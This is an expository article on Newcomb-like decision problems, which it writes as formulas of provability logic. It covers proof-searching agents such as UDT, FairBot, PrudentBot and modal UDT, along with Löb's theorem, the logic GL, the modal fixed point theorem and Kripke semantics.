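# Newcomb-like decision problems written as formulas of provability logic

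## Newcomb's problem, agents that search for proofs, and provability logic

A decision problem is Newcomb-like when the outcome depends on the agent's choice in some way other than through the ordinary effects of the act, usually because somebody has predicted the choice and acted on the prediction. The two standard accounts of rational choice give opposite recommendations on some of these problems. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they bring about, while evidential decision theory ranks them by how good it would be to learn that the agent had taken them. From 2010 onwards, a few writers on the forum LessWrong tried another approach, writing the whole problem as a computer program in which the agent is a part that proves theorems about the whole. By November 2014 they had moved this model into provability logic, a branch of mathematical logic for reasoning about what a formal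 theory can prove. The logic is simple enough that a person can work out by hand what the agent does, as can a fairly short program.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb-like problems are named after Newcomb's problem, which goes back to a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the version given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in the past has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box.

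| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theorists compare the payoffs within each column of the table. The box is already full or empty, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more either way, so they take both. Evidential decision theorists take one box because one-boxers nearly always find the million. If the predictor's 99% accuracy holds for both kinds of agent, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

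Defenders of two-boxing usually say that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that nothing follows about what is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can always build a problem that rewards a bad decision procedure. For example, a predictor could reward exactly the agents who follow the rule "pick the action that comes first in the alphabet" and punish everyone else, whatever they do. They reply that Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds only to which action the agent will take, not to the reasoning behind it. This distinction is useful even if one rejects their conclusion about rationality, and the later formal work turns it into a precise condition on problems.

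A problem can be Newcomb-like without involving boxes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose an agent plays against a psychological twin who reasons exactly as she does. Her choice does not cause the twin's, but the two choices will match. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place.

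### The problem as a program

A program removes the vagueness about what "prediction" means. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Vladimir Slepnev, building on joint work with Vladimir Nesov, let the universe be a program U() that returns a payoff and calls the agent, a program A(), as a subroutine. With action 1 for one-boxing and action 2 for two-boxing, Newcomb's problem takes a few lines:

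```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0      # the prediction
    if A() == 1:                             # the actual choice
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The predictor is now infallible because the prediction and the choice are two runs of the same code. A() and U() are deterministic and take no input, so each has one fixed output. The agent has the source code of both programs, including its own through quining, a standard programming trick that lets a program refer to its own text. The task is to write an A() that makes U() return as much as possible, without knowing in advance which U() it will be part of.

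Slepnev's first answer, in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), was an agent that searches through formal proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "A()=a implies U()=u", picks the theorem with the largest u, and returns the matching a. In Newcomb's problem, it is easy to prove from the code of U() alone that A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000 and that A()=2 implies U()=1,000.

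This is an odd way to consider one's options, because "implies" here is the material conditional, which is true whenever its first half is false. If the agent returns 1, then "A()=2 implies U()=u" is true for every u. Slepnev pointed out that the theorem the agent acts on does not have this problem. By returning the action, the agent makes the first half true, so it must get the stated payoff. A reader of the post replied that this argument does not support the theorems about the actions not taken, which have no meaning as claims about what would have happened, beyond the fact that the search found them.

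The limit on proof length was an arbitrary constant that nothing in the universe program determines, while a search without a limit might stop at a misleading proof before it reached the right one. So the 2011 version gave the agent a provability oracle, an imaginary device that answers at once whether a given sentence has a proof of any length, and neither the constant nor the order of the search matters any more. (Slepnev obtained it from a halting oracle, which answers whether a given program ever stops: a program that tries all proofs in turn, looking for one of φ, stops exactly when φ has a proof.)

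The new agent first applies a safeguard called the chicken rule. If the theory proves that A() does not return a certain action, the agent immediately returns that action. Otherwise, for every action a, it looks for some u such that the theory proves "A()=a implies U()=u". It returns the action with the highest u, or gives up if no payoff is provable for some action.

The agent one-boxes, provided the theory proves only truths. The theory proves the two conditionals above from the code of U(). Suppose it also proved a rival conditional, such as that A()=1 implies U()=42. The two payoffs for action 1 contradict each other, so the theory would then prove that A() does not return 1. The safeguard would make the agent return 1, so the theory would have proved a falsehood. Therefore the theory proves no rival conditional, and the agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1.

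The agent does not need to be told which parts of U() are copies of itself. If a differently written program made the prediction, and the theory could prove that this program always returns what A() returns, the same conditionals would be provable and the agent would still one-box. But the argument assumes that the theory proves only truths, which the theory cannot prove about itself. So an agent of this kind cannot reproduce the reasoning by which an outside observer knows what it will do. Saying more requires knowing what theories of arithmetic can prove about their own proofs.

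### Peano arithmetic, the box and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, with axioms for zero, successor, addition, multiplication and induction. Formulas, proofs and programs can all be coded as numbers, so PA can also express statements about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* constructs an arithmetical formula that holds of p and x when p codes a correct PA proof of the formula with code x. "x is provable" then means that such a p exists. The notation □φ abbreviates "PA proves φ", so □(2+2=4) is a true sentence of arithmetic. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0=1, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent.

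PA is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. So if PA is sound and proves that A() returns 1, then A() does return 1. Logicians generally believe that PA is sound, and all the results about these agents depend on this.

The converse fails. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to build a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own unprovability. If PA is sound, the sentence has no proof and is therefore true. By his second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥. So although PA proves that 0 is not 1, it does not prove that "0=1" has no proof.

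Löb's theorem generalizes this. Since PA is sound, every sentence of the form □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") is true, and one might expect PA to prove all of them. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves such a sentence only when it already proves φ:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

(The sign ⊢ means "proves".) Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about whether PA proves a sentence that asserts its own provability, meaning a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ □B. It does, because PA proves □B → B and so, by Löb's theorem, proves B.

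The proof uses three facts about the box. If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ. PA proves □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ). And PA proves □φ → □□φ. Suppose now that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Gödel's method of self-reference supplies a sentence B such that PA ⊢ B ↔ (□B → φ). Then:

1. PA ⊢ □B → □(□B → φ), from the definition of B and the first two facts.
2. PA ⊢ □B → (□□B → □φ), from line 1 and the second fact.
3. PA ⊢ □B → □φ, because the third fact supplies □□B.
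4. PA ⊢ □B → φ, by the supposition that □φ → φ.
5. PA ⊢ B, because line 4 is just what B is equivalent to.
6. PA ⊢ □B by the first fact, and so PA ⊢ φ by line 4.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses PA's consistency, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove ⊥.

Löb's theorem applies even to simple agents that act on proofs about themselves. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study players who can read each other's source code. Their simplest conditional cooperator, FairBot, cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also looks consistent with the rule. To prove this, let P be "the first cooperates" and Q "the second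 cooperates". By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □Q → P and □P → Q. Since a proof of P∧Q would yield a proof of each, PA also proves □(P∧Q) → (P∧Q). By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P∧Q. The argument requires only that each program follows the rule, so the two can have different code.

Patrick LaVictoire, a coauthor of the paper, later wrote an introduction to the theorem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organization behind much of this work. In *New report* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the introduction, he explains that the 1955 result is of interest because of the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

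### The logic GL and what Solovay's theorem licenses

None of the steps in the proof of Löb's theorem looked inside φ, or at how one codes proofs as numbers. Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL) keeps only what such arguments use. Its formulas consist of propositional variables, ⊥, the usual connectives (not, and, or, implies) and the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these axioms:

- every propositional tautology
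- □(A→B) → (□A→□B), the distribution axiom
- □(□A→A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem stated inside the logic

GL's two rules of inference let one infer B from A and A→B, and □A from a theorem A. The second rule applies only to theorems; the formula A → □A is not a theorem, since a sentence can be true but unprovable. The formula □A → A is not a theorem either, and adding it as an axiom would make GL inconsistent. The second rule would give □(□⊥→⊥), □⊥ would follow by Löb's axiom, and ⊥ would then follow by the new axiom.

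The third fact used above, □A → □□A, can be derived, so it need not be an axiom. Let B be A∧□A. Since A is a conjunct of B, □B implies □A, so A and □B together imply B. Hence A → (□B→B) is a theorem. Necessitation and distribution give □A → □(□B→B), and Löb's axiom then gives □A → □B. Since □A is also a conjunct of B, □B implies □□A, and therefore □A → □□A.

GL also proves □¬□A → □⊥ for every A, which means that if PA proved that any particular sentence has no proof in PA, PA would be inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so saying that even one sentence is unprovable amounts to saying that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot prove that one of its own searches in PA will find no proof. This is why Slepnev's agent cannot rule out rival payoffs.

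How good a substitute for PA is GL? To compare them, assign a sentence of arithmetic to each variable of a modal formula and read each box as "PA proves". Robert Solovay's completeness theorem of 1976 states that

GL ⊢ A if and only if PA proves the translation of A under every such assignment.

The direction from GL to PA requires checking that PA obeys GL's axioms and rules. The other direction is hard. Solovay started with a formula that GL does not prove and took a finite tree-shaped model in which the formula fails. By simulating the tree inside arithmetic, he found sentences for which PA does not prove the formula's translation.

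By the theorem, if GL proves a formula, then PA proves every instance of it, that is, every result of substituting sentences of arithmetic for its variables. Conversely, as Benja Fallenstein explains in *A primer on provability logic* (2014), one can show that GL proves a formula by arguing informally that PA proves every instance, without memorizing the axioms of GL. A single instance is not enough, since PA proves many sentences that could be substituted for the variable p, but GL does not prove p itself. A closed formula, which has no variables, has only one translation into arithmetic, so GL proves the formula exactly when PA proves that translation. The behaviour of the agents described here can be expressed in closed formulas.

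Unlike provability in PA, provability in GL is decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether GL proves any given formula. This can take a lot of computation in the worst case, since the problem is PSPACE-complete (as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory), but Fallenstein suggested that the formulas of interest may be short enough for this not to matter. The oracle of the 2011 model, which no computer could have, is therefore unnecessary for any agent and universe that can be described in GL.

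The drawback of GL is that it has no quantifiers, so it can express "for every action" or "for every opponent" only by listing them, and a problem must have finitely many actions and outcomes. Adding quantifiers is no remedy, because no program can enumerate the always-provable formulas of the quantified logic (a 1986 result of Vardanyan's, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The choice of PA matters little, since GL is correct for a wide range of arithmetical theories, some of them much weaker.

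### Stronger theories and how GL expresses them

Some decision problems depend on facts that PA is too weak to prove. A simple example is FairBot playing against DefectBot, the program that always defects. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA also proves that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it proved that DefectBot cooperates. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is true but not provable in PA. A theory that adds the consistency of PA as an axiom proves it in one line.

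Barasz and colleagues use a sequence of such theories. PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent. The formula □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front. PA+1 adds the axiom ¬□⊥, PA+2 adds ¬□□⊥, and so on. Each of these axioms implies the earlier ones (because □⊥ implies □□⊥), so PA+n is PA with the single extra axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥. The number n is the proof strength.

GL has only one box, for provability in PA, but it can express provability in every PA+n. The deduction theorem of ordinary logic states that a theory with an extra axiom S proves φ exactly when the theory without S proves S → φ. Applied here:

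PA+n proves φ if and only if PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ, which is written □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ).

When n=0, no boxes precede ⊥, so the condition ¬⊥ is trivially true and the formula reduces to □φ, as it should.

Whether an agent searches for proofs in PA or PA+1 can change how it behaves. FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so misses the chance to exploit it. Barasz and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent X when PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. In GL the second condition reads □(¬□⊥ → "X defects against DefectBot"). PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against CooperateBot. If both conditions used PA, two copies of PrudentBot would not cooperate, because each would need a PA proof that the other defects against DefectBot, and that fact is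 again equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove.

Searching for proofs in stronger systems does not remove the difficulty for good. The same paper defines a family of slow cooperators, called WaitFairBot, that require a proof in PA+K, for a chosen K, that the opponent cooperates. Any agent of the kind the paper studies that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with these agents when K is large enough. The paper only sketches the proof of this result.

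### From the oracle to modal formulas

"UDT" in the title of Slepnev's 2011 post stands for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. An updateless agent picks the strategy that is best overall and carries out its part of it, whereas an ordinary agent first updates on what it has observed and then picks the best act. The two approaches give the same result in a problem like the one above, where the agent observes nothing before it acts. The part of UDT used in the models is the idea that the agent chooses the output of a computation that may occur in several places. Slepnev credited the earlier ideas to Dai, Nesov and Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, and claimed only the particular formalization as his own.

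The work on the Prisoner's Dilemma came next. It began at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013, and the paper is dated 23 January 2014. Slepnev had already proved, in an unpublished draft, that FairBot cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues called their players modal agents because a formula of GL describes each one's behaviour, and two of the authors wrote a program that computes how any two modal agents play against each other. They remark that the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchanged source code is analogous to Newcomb's problem. They also defend unlimited proof searches because Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of bounded length, so ordinary programs with suitable limits can reproduce the results.

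Slepnev then combined the two lines of work in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014), which restates UDT with a halting oracle as a set of formulas in GL. A copy on the Alignment Forum, under his user name cousin_it (2017), is dated 24 August 2017. That cannot be the date of first publication, because replies to the post date from 5 November 2014 and Fallenstein's primer, dated 15 November 2014, refers to the proposal as recent. Slepnev presented the post as a simplified introduction to existing ideas. Fallenstein thought this too modest, because the restatement put UDT and the modal agents into one framework and allowed a general definition, which Fallenstein sketched in a reply, of a "decision theory" and a "decision problem" as two sets of modal formulas that plug into each other.

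## How a decision problem is written as modal formulas

### From two programs to two formulas

Fallenstein explained the translation with a universe simpler than Newcomb's problem. The agent has two actions, and the universe pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10
    return 5

def A():
    if provable("A() == 1 implies U() == 10"):
        return 1
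    return 2
```

Here `provable` is the oracle, which reports whether a statement is provable in PA. The agent wants 10 and checks whether action 1 provably leads to it. It doesn't need to check action 2, because it returns 2 by default.

PA talks about numbers, so the first step is to turn claims about programs into arithmetic. There is an arithmetical formula Run(m, n) that is true exactly when the program with code m halts and returns n, and a similar formula exists for programs that may consult a halting oracle. "A() returns 1" and "U() returns 10" are therefore sentences of arithmetic. Call them a and u. By following the code of the two programs, PA proves:

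- u ↔ a, from the code of U()
- a ↔ □(a → u), from the code of A()

Nothing else about the programs matters for the decision, so we can treat a and u as propositional variables, even though they are long arithmetical sentences. Substituting a for u in the agent's formula gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a whatever a is, so □(a → a) is true and the solution is a = ⊤, where ⊤ is the always-true sentence. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

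If we swap the payoffs so that action 2 yields 10, the universe's formula becomes u ↔ ¬a, and the agent's becomes a ↔ □(a → ¬a), which simplifies to a ↔ □¬a. The solution is a = □⊥. Substituting □⊥ for a on the right-hand side gives □¬□⊥, which means "PA proves its own consistency". By Gödel's second theorem, this holds exactly when PA is inconsistent, which is what □⊥ means. Since PA is consistent, □⊥ is false, so the agent takes action 2 and again gets 10.

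This time, however, PA does not prove what the agent does, because "A() does not return 1" is equivalent to the consistency of PA. So one has to determine the action from whether the formula is true, not from whether PA proves it. Barasz and colleagues adopted the same convention for their players, each of which cooperates if its formula is true of the ordinary natural numbers and defects if it is false.

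The action and the outcome are both sentences with fixed truth values, so it may seem strange to say that one depends on the other, just as it would be strange to say that "1+1=2" causes "2+2=4". Slepnev answered that the dependence comes from how the sentences are built, since the sentence for the action contains the code number of the sentence for the outcome. He called this "logical causality". A reader objected that the name is too broad, because it suggests that one could suppose any mathematical falsehood and ask what would follow, whereas the method only handles suppositions about the agent's own action.

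### The four definitions

The general definitions are Fallenstein's. They use lists of formulas throughout, where GL proves that exactly one formula in the list is true but need not prove which one. We call such a list *exclusive and exhaustive*.

- A **modal universe** is an exclusive and exhaustive list of closed formulas U₁, …, Uₙ. The formula Uⱼ states that outcome j occurs, and outcome 1 is the best.
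- A **modal agent** is an exclusive and exhaustive list of closed formulas A₁, …, Aₘ. The formula Aᵢ states that the agent takes action i.
- A **modal decision problem** is a modal universe with a slot for the agent. It is an exclusive and exhaustive list of formulas P₁(a₁, …, aₘ), …, Pₙ(a₁, …, aₘ), and it becomes a modal universe when the formulas of a modal agent replace the variables.
- A **modal decision theory** is a modal agent with a slot for the universe. It is an exclusive and exhaustive list of formulas T₁(u₁, …, uₙ), …, Tₘ(u₁, …, uₙ) in which every variable stands inside a box.

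If several outcomes are equally good, one joins them with "or". For example, if the original outcomes O₂, O₅ and O₇ tie for best, the formula for the top level is O₂ ∨ O₅ ∨ O₇.

When there are only two actions, a single variable a is enough, with ¬a for the other action. With separate variables a₁ and a₂, the definition of a decision problem would also require the list to be exclusive and exhaustive when both variables are true or both are false, which no agent can bring about. Fallenstein considered requiring this only when exactly one variable is true, but guessed that the change was not worth the trouble.

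The term "modal agent" has changed meaning slightly since the Prisoner's Dilemma paper, where it meant a player, such as FairBot, with a placeholder for its opponent. In the newer vocabulary, such a player is closer to a decision theory, which has a placeholder for the universe instead. A modal agent in the newer sense has no unfilled placeholders.

### Why the boxes are needed on one side only

The universe's formulas may mention the action anywhere, while the agent's formulas may mention the outcome only inside boxes. For programs, the reason is that U() can call A(), but if A() also called U(), each would wait for the other and neither would return.

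In formulas, the same trouble shows up as equations with no solution or with too many. Let the universe be u ↔ a, and suppose the agent could use u without a box:

| Agent's rule | After substitution | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| a ↔ u | a ↔ a | every sentence |
| a ↔ ¬u | a ↔ ¬a | none |
| a ↔ □u | a ↔ □a | ⊤ |
| a ↔ ¬□u | a ↔ ¬□a | ¬□⊥ |

The boxed versions are Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability and is provable by Löb's theorem, and Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability and to the consistency of PA. Barasz and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier proposal by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, who looked for consistent combinations of strategies that respond to each other's output. In many interesting cases there are several such combinations, or none, so the proposal does not give an algorithm.

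It is enough for the u's in the decision theory to be inside boxes. The problem's formulas Pⱼ(a) replace the u's, so every a in the result is also inside a box, whether or not it was inside one in the problem.

### The fixed point theorem

A formula F(p) is modalized in p if every occurrence of p lies inside a box. The theorem that makes the definitions work has two parts:

- **Existence.** If F(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula H such that GL ⊢ H ↔ F(H). H does not contain p, and all its variables already occur in F.
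- **Uniqueness.** If H and I both satisfy this condition, then GL ⊢ H ↔ I.

According to *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics* (2019), de Jongh and Sambin independently proved that a solution exists. *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (2017) reports that Bernardi, Sambin and de Jongh independently discovered that it is unique. The solution can also be computed with de Jongh and Sambin's algorithm, which *Lewisian Fixed Points I* (2019) describes as turning F into H.

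Both parts depend on a fact about replacing one formula by another. If φ and ψ are equivalent, and provably so, then one may replace φ by ψ anywhere, even inside boxes:

(φ ↔ ψ) ∧ □(φ ↔ ψ) → (F(φ) ↔ F(ψ)).

*Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (2026) proves the analogous statement for logics with two boxes. If F is modalized, all the replacing happens inside boxes, and the second condition alone is enough. Uniqueness then takes three lines:

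1. GL ⊢ □(H ↔ I) → (F(H) ↔ F(I)), because F is modalized.
2. GL ⊢ □(H ↔ I) → (H ↔ I), because H is equivalent to F(H) and I to F(I).
3. GL ⊢ H ↔ I, by Löb's theorem.

Existence is easiest to show when F(p) is a single boxed formula □φ(p). The solution is then □φ(⊤), obtained by replacing p with ⊤ ("true"). This gives the two results above, since □(a → a) becomes □(⊤ → ⊤), which is equivalent to ⊤, and □¬a becomes □¬⊤, which is equivalent to □⊥.

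Let H be □φ(⊤). Then H is equivalent to □φ(H). If H holds, it is provable that H holds, so H can replace ⊤ inside the box, which gives □φ(H). Conversely, suppose □φ(H), so that PA proves φ(H). Within PA, assuming H allows ⊤ to replace H in φ(H), which gives φ(⊤). PA therefore proves H → φ(⊤). Since H is □φ(⊤), this means □(□φ(⊤) → φ(⊤)), and Löb's axiom gives □φ(⊤), which is H.

Decision problems usually need several formulas, one for each action. *A primer on provability logic* states the theorem for several formulas. A proof in the comments solves the first equation for its variable while treating the others as given, substitutes the answer into the next equation, and repeats.

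The primer also states that uniqueness covers solutions in the full language of arithmetic, which connects the formulas to the programs. The sentence "A() returns 1" refers to the code of a particular program, but PA proves that it satisfies the agent's equation and is therefore equivalent to the short modal formula that solves the equation. Two programs that implement the same agent in different ways therefore give the same answer.

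These proofs rely heavily on Löb's theorem, but the theorem alone does not guarantee fixed points. *Fixed points in abstract provability structures* (2026) constructs a simplified algebraic setting in which a form of Löb's theorem holds and some self-referring equations still have no solution. The fixed point theorem also fails in the version of GL with quantifiers, where Franco Montagna found a modalized formula without a fixed point. This is another reason to list the actions and outcomes one by one.

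Now take any modal decision theory T and any modal decision problem P with matching numbers of actions and outcomes. Putting P into T gives the equations

Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P₁(A₁, …, Aₘ), …, Pₙ(A₁, …, Aₘ)), for i = 1, …, m.

Their right-hand sides are modalized, so some closed formulas A₁, …, Aₘ solve them. The outcomes are then Uⱼ = Pⱼ(A₁, …, Aₘ). Any other solution is provably equivalent to this one and leads to provably equivalent outcomes. Because the lists are exclusive and exhaustive, exactly one action formula and exactly one outcome formula are true, so each pair of a theory and a problem has one action and one outcome.

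### Fair problems

Fallenstein turned Yudkowsky and Soares's defence of Newcomb's predictor, that she responds only to the agent's action, into a condition on formulas. A modal decision problem is *provably extensional*, or fair, if for every outcome j

GL ⊢ (a₁ ↔ b₁) ∧ … ∧ (aₘ ↔ bₘ) → (Pⱼ(a₁, …, aₘ) ↔ Pⱼ(b₁, …, bₘ)).

In words, it is provable that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. Slepnev had used "fair" differently in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where a universe is unfair if there is some action for which the agent cannot prove any payoff.

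There is an easy way to recognize many fair problems. If the action variables all stand outside boxes, the condition is an ordinary propositional tautology, and GL proves every tautology. The problem u ↔ a is fair because (a ↔ b) → (a ↔ b) is trivially true. The formulas may still contain boxes, as long as no action variable is inside one. A universe that gives the prize for action 1 if PA is consistent, and for action 2 if it is not, has the formula

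u ↔ (a ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (¬a ∧ □⊥).

This problem is fair, although PA cannot prove that an agent who always takes action 1 wins the prize. Fairness means that the action determines the outcome, but it can be hard to find out which outcome each action leads to.

If GL proves φ ↔ ψ, then it also proves F(φ) ↔ F(ψ). This substitution rule doesn't guarantee that every modal problem is fair, because the fairness condition starts only from the assumption that the two agents' actions coincide, which might be true without being provable.

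Fallenstein's counterexample uses F(p) = □p, with ⊤ for one agent's action and ¬□⊥ for the other's. If substitution worked without a proof of equivalence, GL would prove

(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥).

Since ⊤ and □⊤ are both true, this reduces to ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, "if PA is consistent, then PA proves its own consistency". That is false, so GL does not prove it, because GL proves only true statements. In the corresponding decision problem, one agent always takes action 1 and another takes it if PA is consistent. Both take action 1, but a universe that rewards only agents whose action 1 is provable in PA will reward only the first.

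The substitution rule still excludes the crudest kind of unfairness, such as a predictor who rewards agents for following the alphabetical rule. Two agents that provably take the same action always get the same outcome, whatever their code looks like. A modal problem can be unfair only by treating agents differently when they take the same action but PA cannot prove it.

### Newcomb's problem in two encodings

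The story of the two boxes leaves out how the predictor makes her prediction. A formal version has to specify this, and two natural choices lead to different problems. Let a mean that the agent takes only box B, so that ¬a means that the agent takes both boxes.

In Slepnev's program the predictor runs the agent. Box B is then full exactly when a is true. The other possibility is that the predictor looks for a proof, and fills box B exactly when PA proves that the agent will one-box, so that the box is full exactly when □a is true. For each payoff, one combines the condition on the choice with the condition on the box:

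| Payoff | Predictor runs the agent | Predictor looks for a PA proof |
|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | ¬a ∧ a (impossible) | ¬a ∧ □a |
| $1,000,000 | a ∧ a, which is a | a ∧ □a |
| $1,000 | ¬a ∧ ¬a, which is ¬a | ¬a ∧ ¬□a |
| $0 | a ∧ ¬a (impossible) | a ∧ ¬□a |

When the predictor runs the agent, only two outcomes are possible, and the problem reduces to u ↔ a, where u means the agent gets the million. This is the same formula as in the example with payoffs 10 and 5. The variable a is outside all modal boxes, so the problem is fair. The encoding uses one variable for both the prediction and the choice, which is legitimate only because the two provably agree.

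The proof-seeking predictor's problem needs all four formulas and is not fair. An agent with a = ⊤ and one with a = ¬□⊥ both one-box, but PA proves this only of the first. The first agent therefore gets the million, while the second opens an empty box. If PA is sound, the predictor never fills the box for a two-boxer, but she also leaves it empty for one-boxers whose choice PA cannot prove.

No agent ever gets the $1,001,000 in the top row for this predictor. She would have to take both boxes although PA proves that she takes one, which is impossible because PA is sound. But PA usually cannot rule this outcome out. To do so, it would have to prove □a → a, and by Löb's theorem it proves that only if it proves a. So for every agent who takes both boxes, even unconditionally, PA cannot prove that she doesn't get $1,001,000. An agent that reasons in PA has to choose without being able to rule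 this out.

### Modal UDT

The definition of modal UDT is short when stated as an algorithm:

```
for each outcome j, from best to worst:
    for each action i, in order:
        if PA proves "I take action i → outcome j occurs":
            take action i
take the default action
```

In Slepnev's own, equivalent formulation, the agent first collects every provable sentence of the form "this action implies that outcome" and then picks the action with the best outcome. Unlike the 2011 agent, modal UDT has no separate chicken rule.

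With two actions and two outcomes there are four checks. Let a be action 1 and ¬a action 2, and let u be the good outcome and ¬u the bad one. The agent checks in this order:

1. □(a → u): if so, take action 1.
2. □(¬a → u): if so, take action 2.
3. □(a → ¬u): if so, take action 1.
4. □(¬a → ¬u): if so, take action 2.

If all four fail, it takes the default action. When the default is action 2, the agent takes action 1 in exactly two cases: the first check succeeds, or the first two fail and the third succeeds. The formula is

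a ↔ □(a → u) ∨ (¬□(¬a → u) ∧ □(a → ¬u)).

When the default is action 1, one must add the case in which every check fails:

a ↔ □(a → u) ∨ (¬□(¬a → u) ∧ (□(a → ¬u) ∨ ¬□(¬a → ¬u))).

Because of the third check, modal UDT takes action 1 if it can prove that action 1 leads to the bad outcome and can prove nothing about action 2. One might not expect a sensible agent to prefer a provably bad outcome to an outcome it can prove nothing about.

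In the general case, the formula for an action i other than the default is true when □(aᵢ → uⱼ) holds for some outcome j and every earlier check fails. The default action's formula has an extra clause for the case in which no check succeeds. Either some check is the first to succeed or none succeeds, so GL proves that the agent takes exactly one action. Fallenstein also gave a cruder method that works for any program of this kind. One lists every possible pattern of answers from the oracle, runs the program on each, and joins with "or" the patterns that lead to a given action. Two actions and two outcomes give 16 patterns, and Newcomb's problem with the proof-seeking predictor, which has four outcomes, gives 256.

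These formulas contain a as well as u, but a modal decision theory has variables only for outcomes. Since a occurs only inside boxes, the fixed point theorem lets one eliminate it by solving for a in terms of u, and the solution is still modalized in u. Like quining in programs, this step lets the agent refer to its own action without having a variable for it.

To raise the agent's proof strength to n, so that it searches for proofs in PA+n, one replaces each □(a → u) with □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → (a → u)) and changes the other checks in the same way. This adjustable strength matters for the later proof that modal UDT can do best on any fair problem.

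Modal UDT one-boxes against the predictor who runs it. Let action 1 be one-boxing and u be getting the million, so that the problem is u ↔ a. The first check is whether PA proves a → u, which is equivalent to a → a. It does, so the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000 without using the remaining checks or the default action. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that the agent one-boxes, which the theory could not prove in the 2011 model.

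The order of the actions matters here in a way that the payoff does not reveal. Suppose the agent considers two-boxing first. Its first check is then □(¬a → u), which is equivalent to □(¬a → a) and so to □a. If PA proves that the agent one-boxes, the agent takes both boxes. If PA does not prove it, the agent goes on to the check for one-boxing, which succeeds as before. Its formula is therefore

a ↔ ¬□a,

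and the solution is ¬□⊥. The agent still one-boxes and still gets the million, because PA is consistent, but PA no longer proves that it does. The predictor who runs the agent pays both versions alike. With the proof-seeking predictor in her place the checks themselves change, and modal UDT ends up taking whatever action its programmer chose as the default.

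## Calculating what an agent does, and what the first computer runs found

The fixed point theorem guarantees that an agent's equation has a solution, and in short cases one can find it by simplifying the equation. But against the proof-seeking predictor, modal UDT makes eight proof searches, several of them about the predictor's own search, and simplifying by hand soon becomes confusing. A more mechanical method is to fill in a small table of truth values from left to right. Barasz and colleagues used the same kind of semantics to compute how their players act against each other.

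### The chain of worlds

Logicians interpret modal formulas in Kripke models. A Kripke model consists of a set of worlds and a relation that determines which worlds are accessible from which. Every formula is true or false at each world, and □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it.

For closed formulas of GL, one model is enough. Its worlds are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the worlds accessible from a world are exactly the lower-numbered ones. At world 0, every formula that starts with a box is true, because there is no lower world where anything could fail. At world 3, □φ is true if φ is true at worlds 0, 1 and 2. The ordinary connectives work inside each world as usual. The simplest formulas get these values:

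| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | false | false | false | false |
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| □□□⊥ | true | true | true | false |

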